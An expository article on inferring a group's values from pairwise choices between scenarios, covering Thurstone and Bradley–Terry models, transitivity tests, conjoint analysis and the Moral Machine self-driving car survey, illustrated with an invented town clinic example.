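# Learning a Group's Values from Pairwise Choices Between Scenarios

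## Why a choice between two outcomes is taken as evidence of value

Pairwise choice is a survey method for measuring what people value. A researcher describes two outcomes, asks a respondent to pick one, and repeats this with many pairs and many people. A statistical model then uses the choices to estimate how much each outcome, or each property of an outcome, is worth to the group. Economists, psychologists and health researchers use the method, often for things that nobody buys or sells.

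Suppose a town has money for one of two clinic plans. Plan A would treat 1,000 patients a year with an average wait of six weeks, and Plan B would treat 900 with an average wait of two weeks. A researcher shows both plans to several hundred residents and asks each to pick one. Counting the picks shows which plan is more popular, but the researcher usually wants to know how much extra waiting the residents would accept so that the clinic can treat more people. If the residents split about evenly, then as a group they seem to value treating 100 more patients about as much as cutting the average wait by four weeks. By asking about enough pairs with different numbers, the researcher can estimate how the town would receive a plan that no resident has seen.

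Each plan is a scenario, meaning a described outcome or situation that a respondent compares with another. The scenarios here differ in two features, the number of patients and the length of the wait. A feature's weight is how much one unit of it raises or lowers a scenario's worth. A forced binary choice is a question with two options and no way to answer "equal" or "undecided".

Stated preferences come from answers to hypothetical questions, while revealed preferences come from real behaviour. For example, residents who pay a private doctor to skip the queue show something about how much they mind waiting. Behaviour is appealing as evidence, but hardly anyone gets to choose a clinic plan for a whole town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that people have preferences even over things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize to win, and that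 one way to learn these preferences is to ask. The reply can be treated either as one more piece of behaviour or as a person's report on her own mind.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four uses of the word "preference": enjoying one thing more than another, judging one thing better than another, favouring someone (as in "racial preferences"), and choosing. A survey records a choice, but the researcher usually hopes to learn the judgement behind it. Hausman argues that in economics this judgement should be a total comparative evaluation, one that takes in every consideration the person finds relevant.

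Utility is a number that represents a preference. Ordinal utility records only the order of preferences. If a resident prefers A to B and B to a third plan, C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. Such numbers exist only if she can rank every pair (completeness) and her rankings do not run in a circle (transitivity), as they would if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Cardinal utility also records the size of the gaps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, where the step from 27 to 29 equals the step from 41 to 43 although the zero point is arbitrary. One choice by one resident provides only ordinal information. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, obtained the gaps from choices between gambles. For example, if a resident finds Plan B as good as a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between theirs.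 Pairwise surveys mostly infer the gaps from how often people choose one option over the other. The result is a relative utility, a number that is meaningful only in comparison with the numbers for other options.

### Wanting for oneself, wanting for society, judging right

The question "Which plan would you choose?" can be read in three ways. A resident with a painful hip may choose Plan B if she answers for herself, because she would see a doctor sooner. She may choose Plan A if she answers for the town. If she thinks the question is about which plan is right, she may consider whether it is fair to make 900 people wait longer so that another 100 get care.

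Health economists have worked on this ambiguity for some time. Dolan, Olsen and colleagues (2002), in *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used*, classified questions partly by whether the respondent has in mind herself, other people, or both. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking 'The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences'*, found that too coarse and asked who uses the treatment, who pays for it and who assesses its value. Suppose a respondent states what she would pay to cure an illness that neither she nor anyone close to her will ever get. Under the older scheme, her answer counts as a social preference because other people benefit. Tsuchiya and Watson object that she is still a private person deciding what to do with her own money. In their view, she expresses a social preference only if she judges from a detached position, for instance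 as an official with authority to decide for the population.

Their distinction seems right, and it means the clinic survey's instructions have to give the resident a role. The distinction does not fully separate wanting something for society from judging it right, since the official's choice already draws on views about how society should operate. But the two can still differ, as when a resident thinks that drawing lots for appointments would be the fairest system but does not want the town to adopt it.

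### Why compare instead of rate

The researcher could also ask residents to score each plan from 0 to 100. In principle, a score gives more information than a choice. But two residents who feel the same about Plan A may give it 60 and 85, because a 60 has no fixed meaning, and training only partly solves this problem. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality project in which the researchers had to run eight additional experiments to put the ratings from seven sessions on one scale. In a comparison, each resident only has to say which plan is better by her own standard.

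Ratings also allow people to call everything important. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), studied how Americans valued different qualities in children. They suspected that ratings and rankings gave different results because some respondents avoided difficult choices by rating every quality equally high. Data from 466 adults in the 1980 General Social Survey fitted that explanation once they removed such respondents. In a clinic survey, a resident could likewise give 95 to both more patients and shorter waits, perhaps sincerely, which wouldn't help the town choose between them. However, Alwin and Krosnick's earlier paper, *The measurement of values in surveys*, used the same survey and found that ratings and rankings put the group's values in a similar order. The two methods differed more in how they showed differences between individuals.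 A town that only wants a rough list of priorities may therefore do fine with ratings.

Another reason given for using choices is that comparing is easier than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven online tasks, each with 100 people, some of whom gave numbers while the others picked the larger of two items. It then converted the numbers into comparisons so that the two groups' answers could be checked in the same way. For distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for those who gave numbers. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. The paper concludes that people do not compare items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, because direct comparison would then have had no such advantage.

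However, those tasks have correct answers, unlike the choice of a clinic plan. The two tasks without correct answers, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, showed smaller gaps in error (29% against 31%, and 22% against 27%). For these tasks, "error" means disagreement between respondents, which need not be a mistake in matters of taste. Shah and colleagues also point out that a comparison yields only one bit of information, so comparing is the better method only when its noise is low enough to make up for that.

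The quality of the answers is a better reason than speed to ask people for comparisons instead of ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where people evaluated computer-generated gestures, a comparison took 25 seconds on average and a rating took 31, a difference too small to matter unless each person makes a hundred or so judgements. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of items, so 19 items need 19 ratings but make 171 pairs. The evidence closest to a survey of values is *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025), which tested paired comparisons against European-style rating questions about liberal democracy. The comparisons took longer, but they were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that they behaved more as a measure of those values should.

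### Why force an answer

A researcher could offer a third option, "about equally good", and still have a comparison, so forcing people to pick one of the two outcomes needs a separate justification.

The main reason to leave out an "equal" box is that it lets respondents avoid the trade-off, as ratings do. Seeing more patients and shortening waits are both good, and a resident who would rather not choose between them can tick "equal" and move on. The town has to choose, because it has money for only one plan. Without the box, the resident must give up one of the two, and the researcher learns which. A forced choice also records slight preferences that a respondent might otherwise report as "equal".

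Forced choices also have a statistical defence. If indifferent residents pick at random, their picks split about evenly, which correctly indicates a utility difference of about zero. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone relied on something like this when he asked students to underline the more serious crime in each pair, guessing if the two seemed equal. The argument fails if undecided people instead favour, say, the option on the left or the one that sounds more respectable.

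Some researchers soften the forced-choice rule. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between improvements in different aspects of their lives, such as the happiness of their family or respect for their traditions. Respondents had to click one of the options, but they could also tick a box saying that the decision made no sense and give a reason, such as indifference. The paper reports over half a million choices by 896 people, and the ticked boxes show researchers where the forced answers are least trustworthy. They do not show whether forcing a choice distorts the answers.

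### Where the method comes from

Thurstone started from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Someone who lifts the same two weights many times will not always call the same one heavier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used this inconsistency as the basis for measurement. If the impression of each weight varies around a typical value, those values must be close together for weights that people often confuse and far apart for weights they rarely confuse. Because this reasoning never uses the objects' physical weight, it should work equally well for handwriting or opinions.

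In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone asked 266 University of Chicago students which offence was worse in each of the 171 pairs that can be made from 19 offences, ranging from vagrancy to homicide. If 90% of them call crime A worse than B, and only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart in seriousness than B and C do. He used the proportions to calculate a position for each offence, then checked how well those positions reproduced the students' choices. The positions implied that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Other pairs were off by as much as 8 or 9 points. Although 56% had called homicide worse than rape, the scale ranked rape as worse because it also took the other comparisons into account. Thurstone was clear that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, which might be quite wrong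 by some outside standard. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" and defended it by arguing that its internal consistency can be checked.

Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use only the order of people's preferences. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and one strong objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. A resident who picks Plan A because she doubts that the wait will be six weeks has not shown that she is patient. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". The objection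 does not rule out the more modest idea that a choice is evidence of a preference if one knows what the chooser believed. Pairwise surveys need only this more modest idea.

Daniel McFadden, later a Nobel laureate in economics, brought the two lines of work together from the mid-1960s onwards. The standard theory of demand dealt with amounts, such as how much bread a household buys at a given price, whereas a commuter chooses either the car or the bus. McFadden started from differences in taste. As the bus fare rises, different people switch to the car at different prices, so the share of people taking the bus changes predictably. Drawing on Thurstone and others, he developed this into what is now called a random utility model, in which each person picks the option whose utility plus a random error is higher. The Bradley–Terry model, common in pairwise surveys, is the version in which the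 probability of picking one option over the other is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities.

The approach then had an unusually clean test when the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area. Before the opening, McFadden's team surveyed travellers and predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden writes in *Access Magazine* that the team had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus, so the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. He adds that researchers have since learned to forecast demand for new products much better by also asking people about well-structured hypothetical choices. A transport forecast can be checked by counting passengers, but most questions about what a group values can't be checked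 this way, so the answers depend more on the assumptions.

### What the inference assumes

A researcher has to make roughly the following assumptions to infer what a town values, and how strongly, from most residents' choice of Plan A.

1. The respondent understands both outcomes, and in the same way as the researcher. Thurstone had to hand out definitions after some students in a trial run did not know the names of the offences. Plain wording can mislead too. Tsuchiya and Watson point out that a 5% rate of future illness among 1,000 people could mean 50 patients whose names are already known, a separate 5% risk for each person, or a 5% chance that all 1,000 fall ill together.

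2. The respondent has a preference to report. She may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the death of one particular friend would be worse than the deaths of two particular acquaintances. Some psychologists also hold that people put their preferences together at the moment of the question, under the influence of its wording. A forced question gets an answer from such people all the same.

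3. She reports it with some error, and the error is random. Slips and passing moods cancel out over many answers. A shared tendency to give the respectable answer does not, however many people take part.

4. She weighs the features against one another. The usual model adds up the weighted features, so that enough extra patients can make up for any increase in waiting (a compensatory choice). This requires, among other things, that the value of a shorter wait does not depend on how many patients the clinic treats.

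5. Her answers can stand alongside those of other people on one scale. Thurstone's theory described one person judging the same pair again and again, but his data came from 266 people who judged each pair once, and he called this "a weak point in the argument". He thought the step safe as long as prejudices for or against some element did not split the group. A town in which half the residents badly want Plan A and the other half badly want Plan B produces the same 50% as a town where hardly anyone minds which plan wins, and in both cases a single scale for the town puts the two plans level.

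## From choice frequencies to relative utilities

The random utility model puts the third of these assumptions, that people report their preferences with random error, into a formula. Suppose each clinic plan has a fixed utility u for a resident. When she answers, she acts on that utility plus an error e. She picks Plan A over Plan B if

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B),

which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The researcher cannot observe the errors, but can assume how often they take each size. If F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is smaller than x, then

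P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

So the probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. If the errors favour neither plan, a gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap widens. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) write the model in this general form in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. The two most widely used versions differ only in the shape of F.

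### Normal and logistic errors

In Thurstone's version the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. His law of comparative judgment is

u(A) − u(B) = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Here z is the point below which the area under a standard normal curve equals the observed share of choices (0.61 for a share of 73%). Each σ measures how much the impression of one option varies, and r is the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. This correlation can be positive if a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples, or negative if an unusually good sample makes the other look worse.

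The full law has too many unknowns to solve if every pair has its own r. Thurstone therefore held r constant, but even then a researcher needs at least five options, which give ten pairs for nine unknowns. Most applications use his simplest case, in which r is zero and every option has the same σ. The gap is then 1.41 × z, in units of σ.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))),

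where e is now the constant 2.718. Turned around, the utility gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 73% choose A, the odds are 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%.

### Three clinic plans

Suppose there is a Plan C (800 patients, one week's wait) in addition to Plan A (1,000 patients, six weeks) and Plan B (900 patients, two weeks). If 73% of residents choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, each utility gap is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model predicts that 88% will choose A over C. Normal errors would give 89%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

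With real data the pairs never agree perfectly, and the researcher looks for the utilities that fit all of them best. The usual criterion is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the choices people actually made. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) writes its logarithm as

log-likelihood = Σ W(i, j) × log P(i over j),

where W(i, j) is the number of times that people chose i over j, and the sum runs over all pairs in both directions. A computer can start with every utility at zero, work out this total, and then nudge the utilities in whatever direction raises it. It stops when no further change helps. At that point the number of wins the model predicts for each plan equals the number the plan actually had.

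Now suppose that only 60% choose A over C. This could easily be chance if ten residents judged each pair, but almost certainly isn't if a hundred did. The best-fitting utilities then give 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C, so the model is off by about 12 points on every pair. The order of the plans still holds, since a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. But the gaps between their utilities no longer mean much, because the direct comparison puts A and C closer together than either is to B. Reporting only the fitted utilities would hide this problem, which is why comparing predicted and observed shares for each pair is useful.

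### What the choices cannot fix

Adding 10 to every plan's utility doesn't change the gaps between plans, so the choice probabilities stay the same, as *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) notes. The researcher therefore has to set the zero point by convention, for example by giving one plan a utility of 0 or making all the utilities add up to 0. This means that a plan with a utility of 0 isn't necessarily worthless, and a plan with a utility of 2 isn't necessarily twice as good as one with a utility of 1. Residents' choices would look the same whether they were delighted with all three plans or disliked them all.

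The unit is arbitrary too. If every utility and every error doubles, each resident makes the same choices. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the spread of the errors, so its utilities are in units of noise. Weak preferences and noisy answers therefore look alike. Suppose the gap between A and B is 1 in one town and 0.5 in another. People in the second town may care half as much about the difference, or they may care just as much but answer in more of a hurry. Comparing gaps within one town is safer, because the same noise affects all of them. In models with feature weights, the ratio of two weights likewise does not depend on the unit.

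Even within one town, that comparison requires the noise to be the same for every pair. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example in which impressions of specimen B vary one and a half times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. He placed the specimens so that 71% of judgments prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times as wide as the gap between A and B. In a clinic survey, a vaguely described plan could have the same effect by making impressions of it vary more.

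The researcher cannot measure the noise by counting mistakes either. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones.

Without noise, however, a slight preference and an overwhelming one would produce the same answers, so the choices would not reveal how far apart the utilities are. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for utilities that add up weighted features. When answers contain no noise and the researcher does not choose the pairs, a modest number of answers is enough to predict most new choices but, for many ways of drawing the pairs, not enough to recover the weights. A researcher who can choose each new pair based on earlier answers can recover the weights, with or without noise. A model that predicts choices well may therefore still have the wrong utilities.

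### When everyone agrees

Suppose the town compares only Plans A and C, and all 100 residents choose A. A gap of 3 gives each of those choices a probability of 95%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes it as a drawback of the model that some estimated probabilities can reach 0 or 1 in this way.

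One unanimous pair does not always cause the problem. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 worked out the exact condition, which can be described by drawing an arrow from each plan to every plan it has beaten at least once. Finite estimates exist, and are unique once the researcher has fixed the zero point, if the arrows lead from every plan to every other, directly or through other plans. If a few residents prefer C to B and a few prefer B to A, the arrows lead from C to A through B, and the estimate is finite even though nobody chose C over A directly. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that asking questions that link all the plans is not enough, because the condition depends on how people answer.

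Near-unanimous pairs cause a milder form of the same problem. If 99 of 100 residents choose A, the gap is 4.6, and if 98 do, it is 3.9. When the split is close to even, one resident's change of mind moves the gap by only 0.04. Thurstone therefore gave less weight to proportions near 0 or 100%. A researcher can also add a penalty for large gaps, which always produces a finite number. But after a unanimous vote, the penalty determines the size of that number, so the town can't learn anything about its residents from it.

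### Can one scale describe the choices?

If each plan has a single utility, and majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then a majority must also prefer A to C. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's simplest case also imply strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the share choosing A over C to be at least as large as each of the other two shares. So does any model that gives each plan one utility and uses the same rising curve to turn every difference in utility into a probability. Replacing the logistic curve with another rising curve would therefore not explain the 60% in the clinic example.

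| Assumption, if 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C | Share that must choose A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | about 88% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 73% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Every answer comes from some transitive ranking | at least 46% |

In the last row, the ranking can differ between people or from one moment to the next. For instance, 60 residents in 100 might rank the plans A, B, C, while 13 rank them B, C, A, another 13 rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 14 rank them C, B, A. These rankings produce exactly 73%, 73% and 60%, although every resident is consistent. The misfit would come from pooling different people.

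*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) provides the best-known evidence that individuals can be inconsistent. Tversky suspected that people ignore small differences in the feature they care about most. Suppose a resident picks the plan with the shorter wait if the waits differ by more than four weeks, and otherwise picks the plan that treats more patients. This rule can lead her to choose plan A over B and B over C, but C over A.

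Tversky designed five gambles to provoke this pattern. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and the last an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with the other three evenly spaced between them. Cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so the chances of winning looked about equal in neighbouring gambles. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who tended towards the predicted pattern, who then judged each pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the higher prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time when comparing the first and last. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

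His second experiment was closer to a survey of values. Students chose which of two applicants a college should admit, given scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among the 15 students he had again selected in advance, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation around transitive preferences. None of the students had noticed their cycles. One who was shown his own said that he must have made a mistake, but also thought the rule behind them was a reasonable way to choose.

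Later work has weakened these results. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test, and with a corrected one they found a significant violation for only one of the eight students in the gambling experiment. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also object to the reasoning. They describe a supervisor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she teaches that day. Over the weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her preferences on any one day are transitive.

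Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the assumption in the last row of the table instead. It is looser than weak stochastic transitivity for the 73% splits in the clinic example, but stricter for larger majorities. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, at least 80% must choose A over C. Overall, the assumption rules out more patterns of choice than weak stochastic transitivity does. The team repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of answers, both from the same student, violated the assumption significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. The team also warns that forced choices can create apparent cycles, because indifferent people produce near-even splits, which can easily form a cycle in a small sample.

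The dispute continues. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's gambling data and four replications. They compared his threshold rule with a model in which people use all the information and weigh the differences on each feature against one another. Both models allow cycles. Among the participants for whom the researchers could make a prediction, two-thirds were best fitted by a model that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity. They also cite earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications, which found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over a fifth of participants. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries designed to produce cycles and found that a cycle can even be the most common pattern.

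Some people seem to choose in circles, at least when an experimenter designs the options to produce this. Tversky said he was not testing whether preferences are transitive in general. A clinic survey with ordinary plans will probably get the order roughly right. The sizes of the gaps are less reliable, because they depend on the much stricter condition in the first row of the table.

### Checking choices against valuations

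If choices reveal preferences plus noise, another measure of the same preferences should agree with the choices once the researcher accounts for the noise in both. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lotteries. In a choice task, a person picks between, say, $20 for certain and a 60% chance of $30. In a valuation task, she states the amount that would make the two options equally good. If she says that $17 for certain is worth as much to her as the lottery, she should choose the $20.

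Since the 1970s, researchers have found that people choose the safer option more often than their valuations imply. Some concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that at least one of the two methods, choice or valuation, is biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 424 experiments from two earlier studies in which the same people had both chosen between options and valued them. The experiments had an average of 161 people each and produced 68,448 pairs of answers in total. The same pattern of safer choices appeared in 80% of them.

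The paper argues that unequal noise could produce such a difference even if preferences are perfectly stable. Noise pulls any split towards 50:50, so the noisier measure will show the more even split. If preferences vary symmetrically around the group's average, and the noise is symmetric and unrelated to them, the two methods should show a majority for the same option, but not necessarily the same percentage. The majorities favoured different options in 23% of the experiments, and the conflict was statistically significant in only 12%. The group's average valuation also predicted its choices well. People chose the safer option 65% of the time when the average favoured it, and 36% of the time when the average favoured the riskier one.

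The agreement was weaker when the researchers linked each person's choice to her own valuation. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow normal curves, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in the two tasks for about 80% of the 84 groups of related experiments. Choices showed more caution than valuations in about half the groups and less in the other half. A rejection could also mean that the assumption of normal curves was wrong, since the valuations were somewhat lopsided.

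The same analysis found choices to be about twice as variable as valuations. If the same preferences underlie both, the extra variation must be noise. Suppose 80% of people's valuations favour one option. If valuations and choices are both normally distributed and choices have twice the spread, only about 66% of choices would favour it. A researcher who took the 66% at face value would overestimate how divided the group is. This interpretation assumes stable preferences, which the analysis often rejects, so some of the extra variation may be real.

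The noise also seems to depend on the question. Choices were about one and a half times as variable as valuations when people compared a guaranteed amount with a two-outcome lottery, but more than three times as variable when the lottery had three outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same amount of noise to every pair, so if people answer more erratically when scenarios are complicated, it will understate how much they care about the differences between those scenarios.

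The valuation task may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people who compared items directly made fewer errors than people who gave numbers. Participants in these experiments worked through a list of choices in which one amount changed from row to row, rather than giving a score from 0 to 100. The researcher recorded where they switched, which yields more information than a single choice. Lotteries are also easy to value because their outcomes are already in dollars.

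O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer where possible. A clinic survey could do this by asking some residents to choose between Plans A and B, and then asking how short Plan A's wait would have to be for the two plans to be equally good. The second answer is in weeks, a unit that does not depend on how noisily people choose.

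## Measuring the effect of each feature: the Moral Machine

With three clinic plans, a researcher can ask residents about every pair. Real plans differ in more ways, such as opening hours, location and cost. Ten features with two possible values (called levels) each make 1,024 plans and 523,776 pairs. No survey could collect enough answers to estimate a separate utility for every plan.

Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by estimating the effect of each feature instead. A computer builds each plan by choosing a random level for every feature, and residents pick between two such plans. Hardly any residents see the same pair, but this doesn't matter because each choice provides some evidence about all the features in it.

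Random assembly also separates features that usually occur together. Existing clinics with short waits may treat fewer patients, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the wait or to the number of patients treated. When a computer sets the levels independently, plans with short waits treat as many patients on average as plans with long waits. If residents choose the short-wait plans more often, the reason must be the wait, or something that residents infer from it.

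### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed what has become the usual summary of such a survey, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). They used it to study how voters choose candidates and what people think about immigrants. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a scenario when one feature changes from a reference level to another:

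AMCE = Σ p(r) × [P(chosen | new level, r) − P(chosen | old level, r)].

Here r is one combination of levels for the scenario's remaining features, and p(r) is the share of scenarios with that combination. The probabilities are averages over all respondents and all the rival scenarios they might see.

Suppose clinic plans differ in waiting time, number of patients and whether they offer evening appointments, and each of these features has two equally common levels. The invented figures below show how often residents choose each plan over one whose features are set at random.

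| Rest of the plan | Chosen with a six-week wait | Chosen with a two-week wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients, no evening appointments | 20% | 44% | +24 |
| 900 patients, evening appointments | 34% | 62% | +28 |
| 1,000 patients, no evening appointments | 36% | 66% | +30 |
| 1,000 patients, evening appointments | 58% | 80% | +22 |
| Average | 37% | 63% | +26 |

The AMCE of the shorter wait is 26 percentage points. The same table gives an AMCE of 20 points for treating 100 more patients, since residents choose plans with 1,000 patients 60% of the time and plans with 900 patients 40% of the time.

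Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this calculation does not assume that errors follow a logistic curve. It also does not assume that the effects of the features add up. The shorter wait helps some plans more than others, and the AMCE is the average of those effects. The researcher still has to assume that residents would answer a pair the same way wherever it came in the survey and whichever plan was on the left.

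However, an AMCE is a change in probability, not a utility. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring, notes that comparing AMCEs does not give the rate at which people would trade one feature for another. The town therefore cannot work out from the 26 and 20 points how many extra patients would make up for another week of waiting.

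### Forty million decisions about car crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used the AMCE on a far larger scale. In June 2016 they opened a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and picked one of the two outcomes. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

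The researchers wanted to measure nine preferences:

- humans over pets
- more characters over fewer
- young over old
- fit over less fit
- higher over lower social status
- women over men
- pedestrians over passengers
- people crossing legally over people crossing illegally
- staying on course over swerving

Visitors worked through sessions of 13 dilemmas, with two for each of the first six preferences in the list and one with a completely random mix of characters. The site varied the other three features at random in every dilemma. Even without the random mixes, about 26 million different dilemmas were possible.

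The researchers excluded impossible combinations from the randomisation, such as a passenger crossing the road illegally. They then compared pedestrians with passengers only in dilemmas without traffic signals, because otherwise the pedestrians' average would have included people who were breaking the law. Except in the completely random dilemmas, the two groups were the same size unless the dilemma was about the number of lives. In that case, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one, plus one to four more. These dilemmas show that people want to save the additional characters, but not how many adults they would sacrifice to save a child.

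By the time of the analysis, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The AMCE for sparing the young was 0.49, meaning that a younger group was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an older one. Every dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 100%, and users must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effects for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were larger, though the article shows them only in a chart. The other six preferences had weaker effects. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47.

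The status effect came from dilemmas that set executives against homeless people, and other researchers have questioned whether users would make such distinctions if they could ask for equal treatment. The preference for the young also conflicts with the advice of a German ethics commission, which said in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that governments must follow the public, but they expected a strong backlash if a car sacrificed children in a dilemma.

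The results held up in several checks. The effects were similar from the first dilemma in a session to the thirteenth, and on both sides of the screen. They were larger among users who opened the written description of the characters, possibly because other users misread some of the drawings, which would pull their choices towards an even split.

### Who answered, and how they differed

Anyone could use the site, and many people probably came because the subject interested them. About 70% of participants were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had gone to college. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and only the small preference for pedestrians changed much. But reweighting assumes that people who visit such a website would choose like people of the same age, gender, income and education who never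 visit it. The worldwide averages also depend on how many people from each country took part.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and then grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

- A Western cluster included North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker than elsewhere.
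- A Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It favoured the young and people of higher status more strongly than the other two, and humans over pets less strongly. It also had strong preferences for women and fit people.

The researchers standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters show where a preference is stronger or weaker than in other countries, not that people in different clusters want opposite things. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the answers reflect real differences between countries, even though the samples were unrepresentative.

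Preferences varied little with users' personal characteristics. Among the 492,921 users who answered questions about themselves, none of the six characteristics the researchers examined (age, education, gender, income, politics and religion) shifted any preference by as much as 0.1. The researchers found no preference on which contrasting groups, such as conservatives and progressives, leaned in opposite directions on average. Both men and women favoured female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly.

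### How the design changes the result

The size of an AMCE depends on which scenarios people compared. In the invented clinic survey, the computer assembled the two plans independently, so half of all pairs had equal waits. The wait could not affect those choices, which halved its AMCE. The figures in the table imply that when the waits differed, residents must have chosen the shorter one 76% of the time. The gap between 76% and 24% is 52 points, twice the AMCE of 26. If the survey had always paired a short wait with a long one, as the Moral Machine did with young and old, the AMCE would have been 52 points.

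Awad and colleagues knew this. After the site had been running for a while, they added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They estimate in their supplement that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve five of the nine effects, including the one for age. The effect for number of lives would stay the same, and the other three would grow. The ranking of the nine preferences therefore depends partly on how the researchers paired the groups.

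The effect of a single character depends on the rest of the scenario. In the completely random dilemmas, replacing a lone adult with a girl raised the probability that users would spare the character by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. Both changes are small compared with the main effects for age and species, probably because a lone character often faced a larger group, and many users would save the larger group whether the lone character was an adult, a girl or a cat.

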